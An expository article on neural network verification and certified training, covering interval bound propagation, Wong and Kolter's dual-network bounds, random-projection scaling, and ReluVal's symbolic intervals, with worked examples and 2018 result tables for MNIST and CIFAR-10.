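# Interval bound propagation and the bounding of neuron ranges in certified training and verification

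## Neuron ranges and the interval rule

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the values inside a neural network when its input may vary within a given region. In verification, these bounds help to prove that no small change to an input can change a trained network's prediction. In certified training, the bounds are part of the loss, which makes such a proof more likely to succeed. IBP needs the least computation of a family of bounding methods, but its bounds are usually the loosest.

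Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ very little from ones it classifies correctly. The usual attack algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for them by moving the input step by step in the direction that raises the classification loss and pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a digit that the network still classified as an eight after an attack of 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that changed the prediction to a two.

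### What a proof has to show

The standard object of study is a feed-forward classifier with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Layer k takes the outputs hₖ₋₁ of the layer before it, forms weighted sums, and replaces negative results by zero:

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

hₖ = max(zₖ, 0)

Here h₀ is the input x, Wₖ is a matrix of weights and bₖ is a vector of biases. The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations, the values that enter the activation function. The last layer has no ReLU. Its pre-activations are the class scores, also called logits, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

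For an input x and a perturbation radius ε, the allowed inputs are all x′ whose every coordinate lies within ε of the same coordinate of x. This set is a box, called the ℓ∞ ball around x. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels on the usual scale of 256. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), points out that the radius has a natural upper limit, because at 0.5 an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

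The margin between the true class and a rival class is the true class's score minus the rival's. The prediction is safe if this margin stays positive over the whole ball for every rival. To prove this, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on each margin over the ball without computing the exact minimum, which is why bounds that take little compute are useful. If a lower bound is negative, the network may have an adversarial example in the ball, or the bound may be too loose.

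A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) classifies IBP and its relatives as incomplete, and notes that complete verifiers often run such a method inside their search to discard cases early.

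Complete verification is computationally hard, since the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Approximation is hard too, at least when the size of a perturbation is measured by the sum of its absolute changes. For this measure, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. In practice, complete verifiers do much better than the worst case. Li and colleagues estimated that, as of about 2022, these verifiers could handle some 100,000 neurons in networks whose training had favoured certification, and some 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers in other networks.

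### Stable neurons, certified radius, certified accuracy

A neuron range is a pair of numbers l and u such that the neuron's pre-activation provably stays between them for every allowed input. The range need not be the tightest possible. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its pre-activation on unchanged for all these inputs, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero for all of them. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and a verifier has to account for the kink at zero. Whether a neuron counts as stable depends on the computed range as well as on the network, because a loose range can straddle zero even when the true one does not.

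Exact methods feel this directly. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, sets out the usual encoding of a ReLU for a mixed-integer solver, in a setting where the network stands in for an expensive function inside an optimisation problem. A binary variable a records whether the neuron is active, and four inequalities tie its output h to its pre-activation z:

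h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ ua

For a stable neuron, the value of a is known beforehand, so the variable drops out. For an unstable one, l and u remain as coefficients, and a wider range between them weakens the relaxation in which the solver temporarily lets a take fractional values. The number of unstable neurons matters even more. An exact verifier must check on the order of 2^U cases in the worst case, where U is the number of unstable neurons (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so tighter ranges that stabilise ten more neurons cut that worst case by a factor of 1,024.

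Branch and bound, the approach behind most competitive complete verifiers in Li and colleagues' survey, works through these cases selectively. It first bounds the margin over the whole ball. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem, either into smaller input regions or into one case where a neuron is active and another where it is inactive. It then bounds the margin in each part and splits again where needed, with tighter bounds generally requiring fewer splits.

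The certified radius of an input, for a given method, is the largest ε at which that method proves that the prediction cannot change. It never exceeds the true radius, beyond which adversarial examples exist. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to find the certified radius by running the verifier repeatedly, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure until the changes fall below a tolerance. The same search with PGD in place of the verifier gives an upper limit on the true radius, because every adversarial example found proves that the true radius is smaller than the ε being tested.

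The usual measure of robustness over a test set is certified accuracy, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. Verified error is the share of remaining examples. Both depend on the verifier as well as the network, so a low certified accuracy may come from a fragile network or a weak verifier.

### The interval rule

Calculating with ranges instead of single numbers is much older than neural networks. Archimedes showed that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7, and Ramon Moore set out the modern technique in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, largely to keep track of rounding and measurement errors. IBP applies the same arithmetic to a network layer by layer, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives "interval arithmetic" as another name for it.

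Take one neuron, with pre-activation w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and suppose that each hᵢ lies somewhere in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper end and every input with a negative weight at its lower end. It is smallest in the opposite arrangement. For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

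lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The second form of the rule describes each interval by its centre m = (l + u)/2 and its half-width r = (u − l)/2. The layer then maps them as follows:

new centre = Wm + b

new half-width = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The two forms agree because W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. The second is handier for reasoning, since it separates where an interval lies from how wide it is. The sign of a weight affects only the centre.

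The ReLU step turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the ends of the interval gives the smallest and largest outputs. The same method works for any increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid. IBP starts from the input box, with lower end x − ε and upper end x + ε, and alternates the two steps up to the last layer. The ranges it obtains before each ReLU are the neuron ranges.

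An ordinary evaluation of the network multiplies by each weight matrix once. The form with W⁺ and W⁻ takes four matrix products per layer, while the form with centre and half-width takes two. Gowal and colleagues therefore use the second form for the weighted sums and switch to end points for the activations. They put the total computation at about two forward passes. The method solves no optimisation problem for any neuron, and its bounds are differentiable almost everywhere in the weights. These two properties later made interval training possible.

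The result is sound because, if the intervals entering a layer contain every value its inputs can take, the outgoing intervals contain every value its outputs can take. The rule computes the extremes over all combinations of values in the incoming intervals, which include every combination that can really occur. The input box satisfies the condition by definition, so the argument carries over from layer to layer. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) give the formal version in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, showing that an input box contained in a larger one always yields an output interval inside the larger box's output interval. A single point is the smallest box, and its output interval is just the network's output at that point, so that output must lie inside the interval for the full box.

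This argument assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Wang and colleagues give the example of an interval from 0.00000001 to 0.00000002, which becomes zero when rounded to seven decimal places and stays zero when the next layer multiplies it by 1,000. Their program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Even so, bounds on the exact output do not necessarily cover what a deployed network computes in floating point, where the result can depend on the order and precision of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point this out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that exploit this dependence and misled every verifier they tested.

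The remaining quantity to bound is the margin, which is the true class's score minus a rival's. Gowal and colleagues fold this subtraction into the last layer, which gives a tighter bound than subtracting the rival's upper bound from the true class's lower bound. Suppose the true class scores 3h and the rival scores 2h, where h is the same hidden value in [0, 1]. Subtracting the score intervals [0, 3] and [0, 2] gives a margin between −2 and 3. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin of h, which lies between 0 and 1. The first range is wider because it allows h to be 0 in one score and 1 in the other.

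### The dependency problem in a small network

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes a steering angle for a hypothetical unmanned aircraft from the distance of an intruder, x, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach, y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, each followed by a ReLU, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

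| Quantity | Interval rule | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y | [11, 27] | [11, 27] |
| x + y | [5, 11] | [5, 11] |
| Output | [0, 22] | [6, 16] |

Both hidden ranges are exact. This holds for the first layer of any network whose input region is a box, because each input coordinate occurs only once in each weighted sum. Both neurons are stable, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is x + 2y, which runs from 6 to 16. The interval rule gives 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove the property.

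An output of 22 would require the first hidden neuron to equal 27 and the second to equal 5. No input produces both values, because the first neuron equals 27 only at x = 6, y = 5 and the second equals 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. By the last layer, IBP has kept only the range of each hidden neuron, so it treats them as independent even though both depend on the same x and y. This is the dependency problem, which affects interval arithmetic whenever a quantity appears more than once in a calculation. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the true range of 2x − x is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2].

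The centre and half-width form shows where the excess comes from. As long as all neurons are active, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|r, with absolute values taken after the weight matrices are multiplied. IBP takes absolute values layer by layer and computes |W₂||W₁|r. In the small network, the input half-widths are 1 and 2, and W₂W₁ is (1, 2) because part of 2x + 3y cancels against x + y. The true half-width is therefore 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. But |W₂||W₁| is (3, 4), so IBP gives 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. The difference arises because IBP loses the cancellation between paths of opposite sign. If all weights were positive, there would be nothing to cancel and its bounds would be exact.

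This loss compounds with depth. For example, a layer of two neurons can compute the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with biases large enough to keep both neurons active. Two such layers in a row double each original input and add a constant, so the true width doubles every two layers, while the interval width doubles at every layer. After twenty layers, the computed ranges are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

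The interval rule also loses precision at unstable neurons. For a ReLU with pre-activation range [−1, 1], it keeps only the output range [0, 1] and discards how the output depends on the pre-activation, so it allows an output of 1 when the pre-activation is −1. The triangle relaxation keeps part of this dependence.

One remedy is to carry the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y forward instead of their ranges, which is the idea behind symbolic intervals. Another is to split the box into smaller ones. Splitting the example at y = 3 gives output intervals of [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half, which together prove the property. Wang and colleagues show that cutting every input range into N equal parts shrinks the overestimate at least in proportion to 1/N. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting is practical for their aircraft networks, which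 have five inputs, but halving every pixel range of a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2^784 boxes.

### From ranges to radii

The same network illustrates how loose ranges affect a certified radius. Scaling the input box about its centre (5, 3) by a factor t keeps x within t of 5 and y within 2t of 3, and t = 1 gives the original box. Measuring y in units of 2 makes t an ordinary perturbation radius.

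The hidden ranges are now 19 ± 8t and 8 ± 3t. Subtracting them with the interval rule gives an output range of 11 ± 11t, while the true range of x + 2y is 11 ± 5t. The property is that the output stays at or below 20. The interval rule proves this when 11t ≤ 9, or up to t = 9/11 (about 0.82), but the property actually holds when 5t ≤ 9, or up to t = 9/5. Up to that point, the hidden pre-activations are at least 4.6 and 2.6, so both ReLUs remain active and the formula x + 2y is valid. Just beyond t = 9/5, the output at the corner with the largest x and y exceeds 20.

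So IBP's certified radius is 9/11, while the true radius is 9/5, 2.2 times as large. The original box's radius lies between the two, so the network is safe on that box but IBP cannot prove it. The gap is far wider on large networks with ordinary training. Li and colleagues report that IBP runs easily on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but gives trivial bounds. IBP is still used as a first step because it takes little compute. The verification algorithm that Le and colleagues published in October 2026 begins by computing one set of interval ranges per layer, then uses the rest of its running time to tighten them.

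## Wong and Kolter's dual bounds, 2017–2018

At an unstable neuron, the interval rule keeps the range of the output but drops its dependence on the pre-activation. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) introduced bounds that keep part of this dependence and need no optimisation solver. They started from a linear relaxation that a complete verifier already used, and they used the resulting bounds to compute neuron ranges, certify predictions and train networks.

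### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU with pre-activation z, output h and range [l, u], where l < 0 < u. Over this range its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the graph by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU. The third keeps h on or below the line joining the ends of the graph. Together they describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, since h = z or h = 0 is already linear. The mixed-integer encoding of the previous section gives the same triangle when the binary variable a can take fractional values.

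The third inequality requires computing l and u in advance, because no straight line lies above the whole graph if z can take any value. The range also determines how much the triangle adds to the true behaviour. The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so widening the range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] makes the area four times as large. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the first triangle permits outputs up to 0.5 and the second up to 1.

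Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these inequalities in a complete verifier called Planet. A satisfiability solver, which searches for consistent true-or-false assignments, fixes neurons as active or inactive one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the relaxed network can still satisfy all constraints. If it cannot, the search discards every case that includes the current choices.

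Ehlers first computes the ranges with interval arithmetic, builds the triangles from them, and then minimises and maximises each neuron's value over the relaxed network. The new ranges give smaller triangles, and the procedure can be repeated. The linear programs also include the conditions for a counterexample, so the tightened ranges only have to cover inputs that might violate the property. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that, because networks are layered, this tightening can also proceed one layer at a time.

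### The linear program and its dual

For one rival class, let c be the vector with 1 at the true class, −1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere. The margin is then c·z_L, where z_L contains the scores of the last layer. The linear program is to minimise c·z_L under these constraints:

- the input lies in the ball of radius ε around x;
- every layer computes its weighted sums exactly;
- every stable ReLU behaves as its linear function;
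- every unstable ReLU satisfies the three triangle inequalities.

Every real behaviour of the network satisfies all the constraints, so the minimum is never greater than the true worst margin. If the minimum is positive, the network does not assign any input in the ball to the rival class.

A solver could compute this minimum, but it would have to solve many linear programs. The small convolutional network that Wong and Kolter tested has 4,804 hidden neurons. Tightening every range takes two programs per neuron, or 9,608 for a single image, before the solver computes the first margin. Training would repeat this work for every image in every pass through the data.

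Duality removes the need for a solver. Every point that satisfies the constraints also satisfies a weighted sum of them, provided the weights on the inequalities are non-negative; the weights on the equalities can be any numbers. If the weights reduce the sum to "margin ≥ some number", that number is a proven lower bound. The dual problem is to choose the weights that make the number as large as possible, and its best value equals the minimum of the original program. But any weights that satisfy the dual constraints give a valid bound, so a bad choice can prevent certification but cannot produce a false certificate.

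### The dual network

Wong and Kolter found that a single backward pass through the network yields such weights. The pass starts from the margin and computes how strongly each earlier value contributes to it. Their formulas start from −c, while the version here starts from c, which reverses the signs but gives the same bound. The layer numbering follows the previous section.

Write âₖ for the coefficients of the hidden outputs hₖ in the margin, and aₖ for the coefficients of the pre-activations zₖ. At the last layer, a_L = c. Passing back through a weighted sum multiplies by the transposed weight matrix:

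âₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀaₖ₊₁

Passing back through the ReLUs turns âₖ into aₖ, one neuron at a time. The coefficient becomes 0 for an inactive neuron and stays the same for an active one. For an unstable neuron, the sign of the coefficient determines which side of the triangle gives the bound.

If the coefficient is negative, the margin is lowest when h is high, so the upper line applies and the coefficient is multiplied by the line's slope, u/(u − l). If the coefficient is positive, the margin is lowest when h is low, and two lower bounds are available, h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. Weighting them by α and 1 − α gives h ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1. The coefficient is then multiplied by α, which the user can choose separately for each neuron.

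These rules have the form of a network that runs in the opposite direction, with the same weights transposed and a different activation function. Wong and Kolter call it the dual network. After the pass reaches the input, the lower bound on the margin is

J = Σₖ aₖ·bₖ + â₀·x − ε‖â₀‖₁ + Σ lⱼ max(−aⱼ, 0)

where the last sum runs over all unstable neurons j in all hidden layers, and ‖â₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input coefficients.

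The first term sums the biases, each multiplied by its coefficient. The second is the contribution of the unperturbed input. The third subtracts ε times the absolute value of each input coordinate's coefficient, because every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The fourth comes from the upper line of the triangle, which passes above the origin and so contributes a constant. Since lⱼ is negative, this term can only lower J, and its magnitude grows with the distance of lⱼ from zero. If all neurons are stable, the fourth term vanishes and J is the exact worst margin.

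A network with one input shows the calculation. Let x lie between −1 and 1, so the centre is 0 and ε = 1. Two hidden neurons have pre-activations z₁ = 2x + 1, with range [−1, 3], and z₂ = 3x + 1, with range [−2, 4]. Both neurons are unstable. The margin is h₂ − h₁ + 1.5.

The backward pass starts with the coefficients −1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. The upper line for the first neuron has slope 3/4, so its coefficient becomes −3/4. For the second, take α = u/(u − l) = 2/3, which gives 2/3. The input coefficient is 2·(−3/4) + 3·(2/3) = 1/2. Then

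J = (1.5 − 3/4 + 2/3) + 0 − 1/2 + (−1)·(3/4) = 1/6

which is positive, so the prediction is safe. Running the same calculation on the negated margin gives an upper bound.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| Dual bound with α = u/(u − l) | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| Linear program solved exactly | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| True range | 1.17 | 2.5 |

### The choice of α

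In this example, α = 1/2 would raise the lower bound to 0.5, the minimum of the linear program. With α = 1 the bound falls to −0.5, and with α = 0 it falls to −1.5, no better than the interval rule. All four values are valid lower bounds on the same margin.

Searching for the best α for every neuron and every bound would require solving an optimisation problem again, so Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l) everywhere. This makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, and the ReLU lies in a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* interprets α as the slope of the lower line and shows that other published methods differ from Wong and Kolter's only in how they set it.

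The fixed value makes the bounds faster to compute. The factor at an unstable neuron no longer depends on the sign of the coefficient that arrives there, so passing back through a layer of ReLUs means multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix Dₖ with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − l). The whole dual network is then linear, and matrices computed for one neuron can be reused for all the others.

### Algorithm 1: the same bound for every hidden neuron

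The formula for J contains the ranges of the hidden neurons, which so far came from nowhere. Algorithm 1 of Wong and Kolter computes them with J itself. The pre-activation of a hidden neuron is the output of a shorter network that ends at this neuron. A vector c that selects the neuron gives its lower bound, and the negated vector gives its upper bound. Both calculations use only the ranges of earlier layers, so the algorithm can work from the input upwards:

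1. Compute the ranges of the first hidden layer with the interval rule, which is exact there.
2. Sort the neurons of the current layer into inactive, active and unstable ones, and form the diagonal matrix Dₖ from their slopes.
3. Multiply the coefficients carried along from earlier layers by Dₖ and then by the next weight matrix Wₖ₊₁. Add the new bias, and start a new set of coefficients for the neurons that are unstable in the current layer.
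4. Combine these coefficients into lower and upper bounds for the next layer, and return to step 2.

Three quantities travel forward in this way. One is the matrix A of coefficients between the input and the current layer, which starts as W₁ and becomes Wₖ₊₁DₖA at each step. Another is a vector β of accumulated biases. The last is a list of coefficients vⱼ, which record how much each earlier unstable neuron j contributes to each neuron of the current layer. For a single neuron, with its own row of A, the bounds are

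lower bound = Ax + β − ε‖A‖₁ + Σ lⱼ max(−vⱼ, 0)

upper bound = Ax + β + ε‖A‖₁ − Σ lⱼ max(vⱼ, 0)

The term ε‖A‖₁ accounts for most of the advantage over the interval rule, because it takes absolute values only after multiplying all the matrices and so keeps the cancellation that the interval rule loses. In the aircraft network of the previous section, both hidden neurons are stable, so Algorithm 1 returns the exact output range.

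Two of the three quantities require heavy computation. The biases need only one vector per layer, but ‖A‖₁ is a sum of absolute values, so computing it requires every entry of A. Forming A takes as much work as sending one vector through the network for each input coordinate, or 784 vectors for a digit image. The corrections for unstable neurons need the individual coefficients vⱼ, which means another vector for each unstable neuron. Looser ranges can increase this work, because they can turn a stable neuron into an unstable one and add a vector to every later layer. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons, and the interval rule requires far less.

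### The comparison with interval bounds

The interval rule, which Wong and Kolter call a naive layerwise bound, required less computation and was the obvious alternative, so they tested how much precision it would lose. Their test network had two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and two outputs, all with random weights, and the perturbation radius was 0.05. For one output, the true range was [1.81, 1.85], while the layerwise range was [−11.68, 13.47], roughly 600 times as wide.

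A factor of 600, spread evenly over the four weight matrices after the first layer, is an overestimate of about five times per layer. Random weights are also an unfavourable case for the interval rule, because positive and negative entries are about equally common and the true output therefore involves a lot of cancellation that the rule cannot account for.

Wong and Kolter concluded that interval bounds are of no use for robust classification. Their results support this for a network trained without regard to the bounds, but they did not test one trained to make its own interval bounds narrow. A year later, Gowal and colleagues trained such networks and reported better verified accuracy than the more sophisticated methods of the time, which calls Wong and Kolter's conclusion into question.

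### Training on the bound

To train a network, Wong and Kolter put the bounds J in place of the margins in the usual loss. For an example with true class y, the standard cross-entropy loss can be written as

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ))

where mⱼ is the margin over rival class j. The loss rises whenever a margin falls. Replacing each mⱼ by its lower bound Jⱼ therefore gives a number at least as large as the loss under any permitted perturbation, even though the worst perturbation may differ from one rival to the next. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this number, because the bounds, including all the ranges inside them, are differentiable almost everywhere in the weights.

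Training can make a network easier to certify by increasing its true worst-case margins and by shrinking the error of the bound, for instance by making fewer neurons unstable. Attack-based training provides no comparable incentive to shrink that error.

On a training example, a positive J for every rival class proves robustness. At deployment the true label is unknown, but a user can still compute the bounds for the network's own prediction and flag any input that can't be certified. If someone changed the prediction by altering a clean image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so certification must fail. The check therefore detects every such adversarial example, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

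The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by 100 fully connected neurons. After about five hours of training, the verified error at radius 0.1 was 5.82%. This was the best verified result at that radius in 2017, but it was soon surpassed.

Wong and Kolter also measured the certified radius of individual images, which is the largest ε for which the certificate holds. J falls as ε grows, so the radius is the value of ε at which J for the strongest rival crosses zero. They found it with Newton's method, which repeatedly follows the function's tangent to zero. The certified radius was about 0.007 for a network with standard training and about 0.1 for the robust one, or about 2 and 25 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

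The ratio of 14 between the two radii does not measure the difference in actual robustness, because the bound is looser for a network with standard training. According to later measurements in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, solving the linear program exactly would raise such radii only slightly, so most of the remaining gap has causes other than the fixed α.

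### Random projections and larger networks

The quadratic cost limited the method to small networks. Wong, Metzen and colleagues removed this cost from training in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) by estimating the two expensive sums instead of computing them exactly.

The estimate relies on a property of the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. If each entry of a vector is multiplied by an independent standard Cauchy number, the sum of the products has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has median 1, so the median of the absolute values of several such sums estimates ‖A‖₁ for a row of A without computing the row itself. The method passes r random columns through the network instead of one column per input coordinate.

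The correction for unstable neurons is a sum of positive parts, and the positive part of a number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value. Computing the plain sum takes one extra vector. The same median estimates the sum of absolute values once the random numbers are multiplied by the factors lⱼ. With r fixed, the computation grows linearly with the size of the network. Most of the experiments used r = 50.

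On a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of graphics card memory at roughly 50,000 hidden neurons, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. For the 2017 MNIST network, ten projections were enough for a test error comparable to that of exact training, and each pass through the data took less than a minute and used less than 700 MB of memory.

The median of a few draws falls below the true sum about half the time, so such an estimate cannot serve as a certificate. Wong and colleagues therefore use it only in training, where an error in either direction only adds noise to the loss. For testing they compute the exact bound, which takes less memory than training because no gradients have to be stored. If the exact bound is still too demanding to compute, a different estimator gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability. For the small MNIST network,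 such a certificate combines 6,572 separate estimates. Wong and colleagues calculate that making all of them hold together with 99% probability requires ten repetitions with 200 projections each, and that every estimated sum has to be enlarged by about 28%.

"Scaling provable adversarial defenses" (2018) extended the dual network beyond plain chains of layers. Each operation has its own dual counterpart, and a program assembles these in reverse order, much as automatic differentiation assembles derivatives. A skip connection, which adds the output of an early layer to a later one, becomes a skip connection in the opposite direction, so the method can handle residual networks, which consist of blocks with such connections. Batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations during training, can be treated as a linear operation. However, it shifts pre-activations towards zero, where ReLUs become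 unstable, and Wong and colleagues found that it made the bounds worse.

The results below are from 2018. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test images that the network misclassifies.

| Data and radius | Network | Hidden neurons | Verified error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 4,804 | 4.99% | 1.37% |
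| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 28,064 | 3.67% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 6,244 | 52.75% | 38.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 62,464 | 46.59% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 107,496 | 46.11% | 31.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 6,244 | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 62,464 | 83.43% | 80.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 107,496 | 78.22% | 71.33% |

The small MNIST network reached a verified error of 4.48% when trained with the exact bound, so the projections raised its error by about half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all three networks improved by a wide margin on the best earlier verified error of 80%.

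Size helped much less at larger radii. At 8/255, the residual network had 17 times as many hidden neurons as the small one and took 35 times as long per pass through the data, yet its verified error was only one percentage point lower. The large network did worse than the small one, both here and on MNIST at radius 0.3, where its verified error was 45.66% against 43.10%. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the bound, whose term ε‖â₀‖₁ penalizes the weights more heavily as the radius grows. Training then sets many filters to zero, which leaves much of a large network unused.

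Their remedy was to train a cascade of networks. They trained the first network, removed the training examples it could certify, trained a second network on the rest, and so on. At test time, the cascade uses the prediction of the first network that can certify its own output. For the residual network at 2/255, the cascade lowered the reported verified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the standard error from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST at 0.1, the best cascade had a verified error of 3.13%.

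These cascade figures carry a weaker guarantee than those for single networks. Suppose the first network certifies an image x. Its prediction is then constant over the ball around x, but it may still fail to certify an altered image x′ in that ball, because the ball around x′ includes points outside the ball around x. If certification fails at x′, the cascade passes x′ to the second network, which may certify a different class. An attacker could thus change the cascade's answer without changing the first network's prediction. The single-network columns are therefore safer to compare with other methods.

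## Symbolic and linear bounds, 2018–2019

Wong and Kolter derived their bounds from the dual of a linear program. In 2018, several other groups reached similar bounds more directly by carrying linear expressions through the network instead of only numbers, as the interval rule does. An expression such as 2x + 3y preserves how a neuron depends on the input, so contributions from different neurons can cancel when a later layer combines them.

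### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, stores two linear expressions in the input for every neuron. For any allowed input, the neuron's value lies between the lower and the upper expression. In the first layer, both expressions equal the weighted sum itself. Later layers combine the expressions of the previous layer according to the signs of the weights, just as the interval rule combines end points:

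upper expression = W⁺ · (upper expressions) + W⁻ · (lower expressions) + b

lower expression = W⁺ · (lower expressions) + W⁻ · (upper expressions) + b

The neuron range follows from these expressions. Its upper end u is the largest value of the upper expression over the input box, and its lower end l is the smallest value of the lower expression. Both are easy to compute, because a linear expression reaches its extremes at corners of the box that the signs of its coefficients determine. The range then decides what happens at the ReLU:

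- If l ≥ 0, both expressions stay as they are.
- If u ≤ 0, both become zero.
- If l < 0 < u, the lower expression becomes zero and the upper one becomes the number u.

The last step, which Wang and colleagues call concretization, discards the neuron's dependence on the input. ReluVal makes one exception and keeps the upper expression if that expression is positive over the whole box.

In the aircraft network of the first section, both hidden neurons are stable, so their expressions 2x + 3y and x + y reach the output unchanged. Their difference, x + 2y, gives the exact range [6, 16].

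The one-input network of the previous section is the opposite case. Its hidden neurons have pre-activations 2x + 1 and 3x + 1, with ranges [−1, 3] and [−2, 4], so both are unstable. ReluVal replaces their outputs by [0, 3] and [0, 4], which gives the margin h₂ − h₁ + 1.5 the range [−1.5, 5.5], the same as the interval rule. Symbolic intervals are never wider than plain ones, but how much narrower they are depends on how many neurons are stable. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation by 85.67%.

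### Splitting the input box

If the output range is too wide to settle the property, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the box. A violation there is a counterexample and ends the search. Otherwise, ReluVal cuts the box in half along one input and bounds each half separately. Smaller boxes give narrower neuron ranges, so more neurons become stable and ReluVal replaces fewer symbolic expressions with numeric bounds. It stops after a preset number of steps, even if the property is still unsettled.

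The choice of which input to cut matters because every cut doubles the work on that part of the box. ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output by going backwards through the network, with a slope of 1 for active neurons, 0 for inactive ones and the interval [0, 1] for unstable ones. It multiplies the largest possible gradient for each input by the width of that input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. If the gradient for some input keeps the same sign over the whole box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases. ReluVal then checks only the two end values and never needs to cut that range.

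Compared with plain intervals and bisection, symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the search by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Halving the depth can save far more than half the time because the number of boxes can double at every level. A search 20 levels deep can produce about a million boxes, compared with about a thousand at 10 levels. Choosing cuts by gradient reduced the running time by up to 96%, and the check for steady inputs reduced it by 17%.

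The main test used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs that score possible manoeuvres. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold whenever the intruder is distant and much slower. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a complete verifier that combines a linear program solver with a search over ReLU states.

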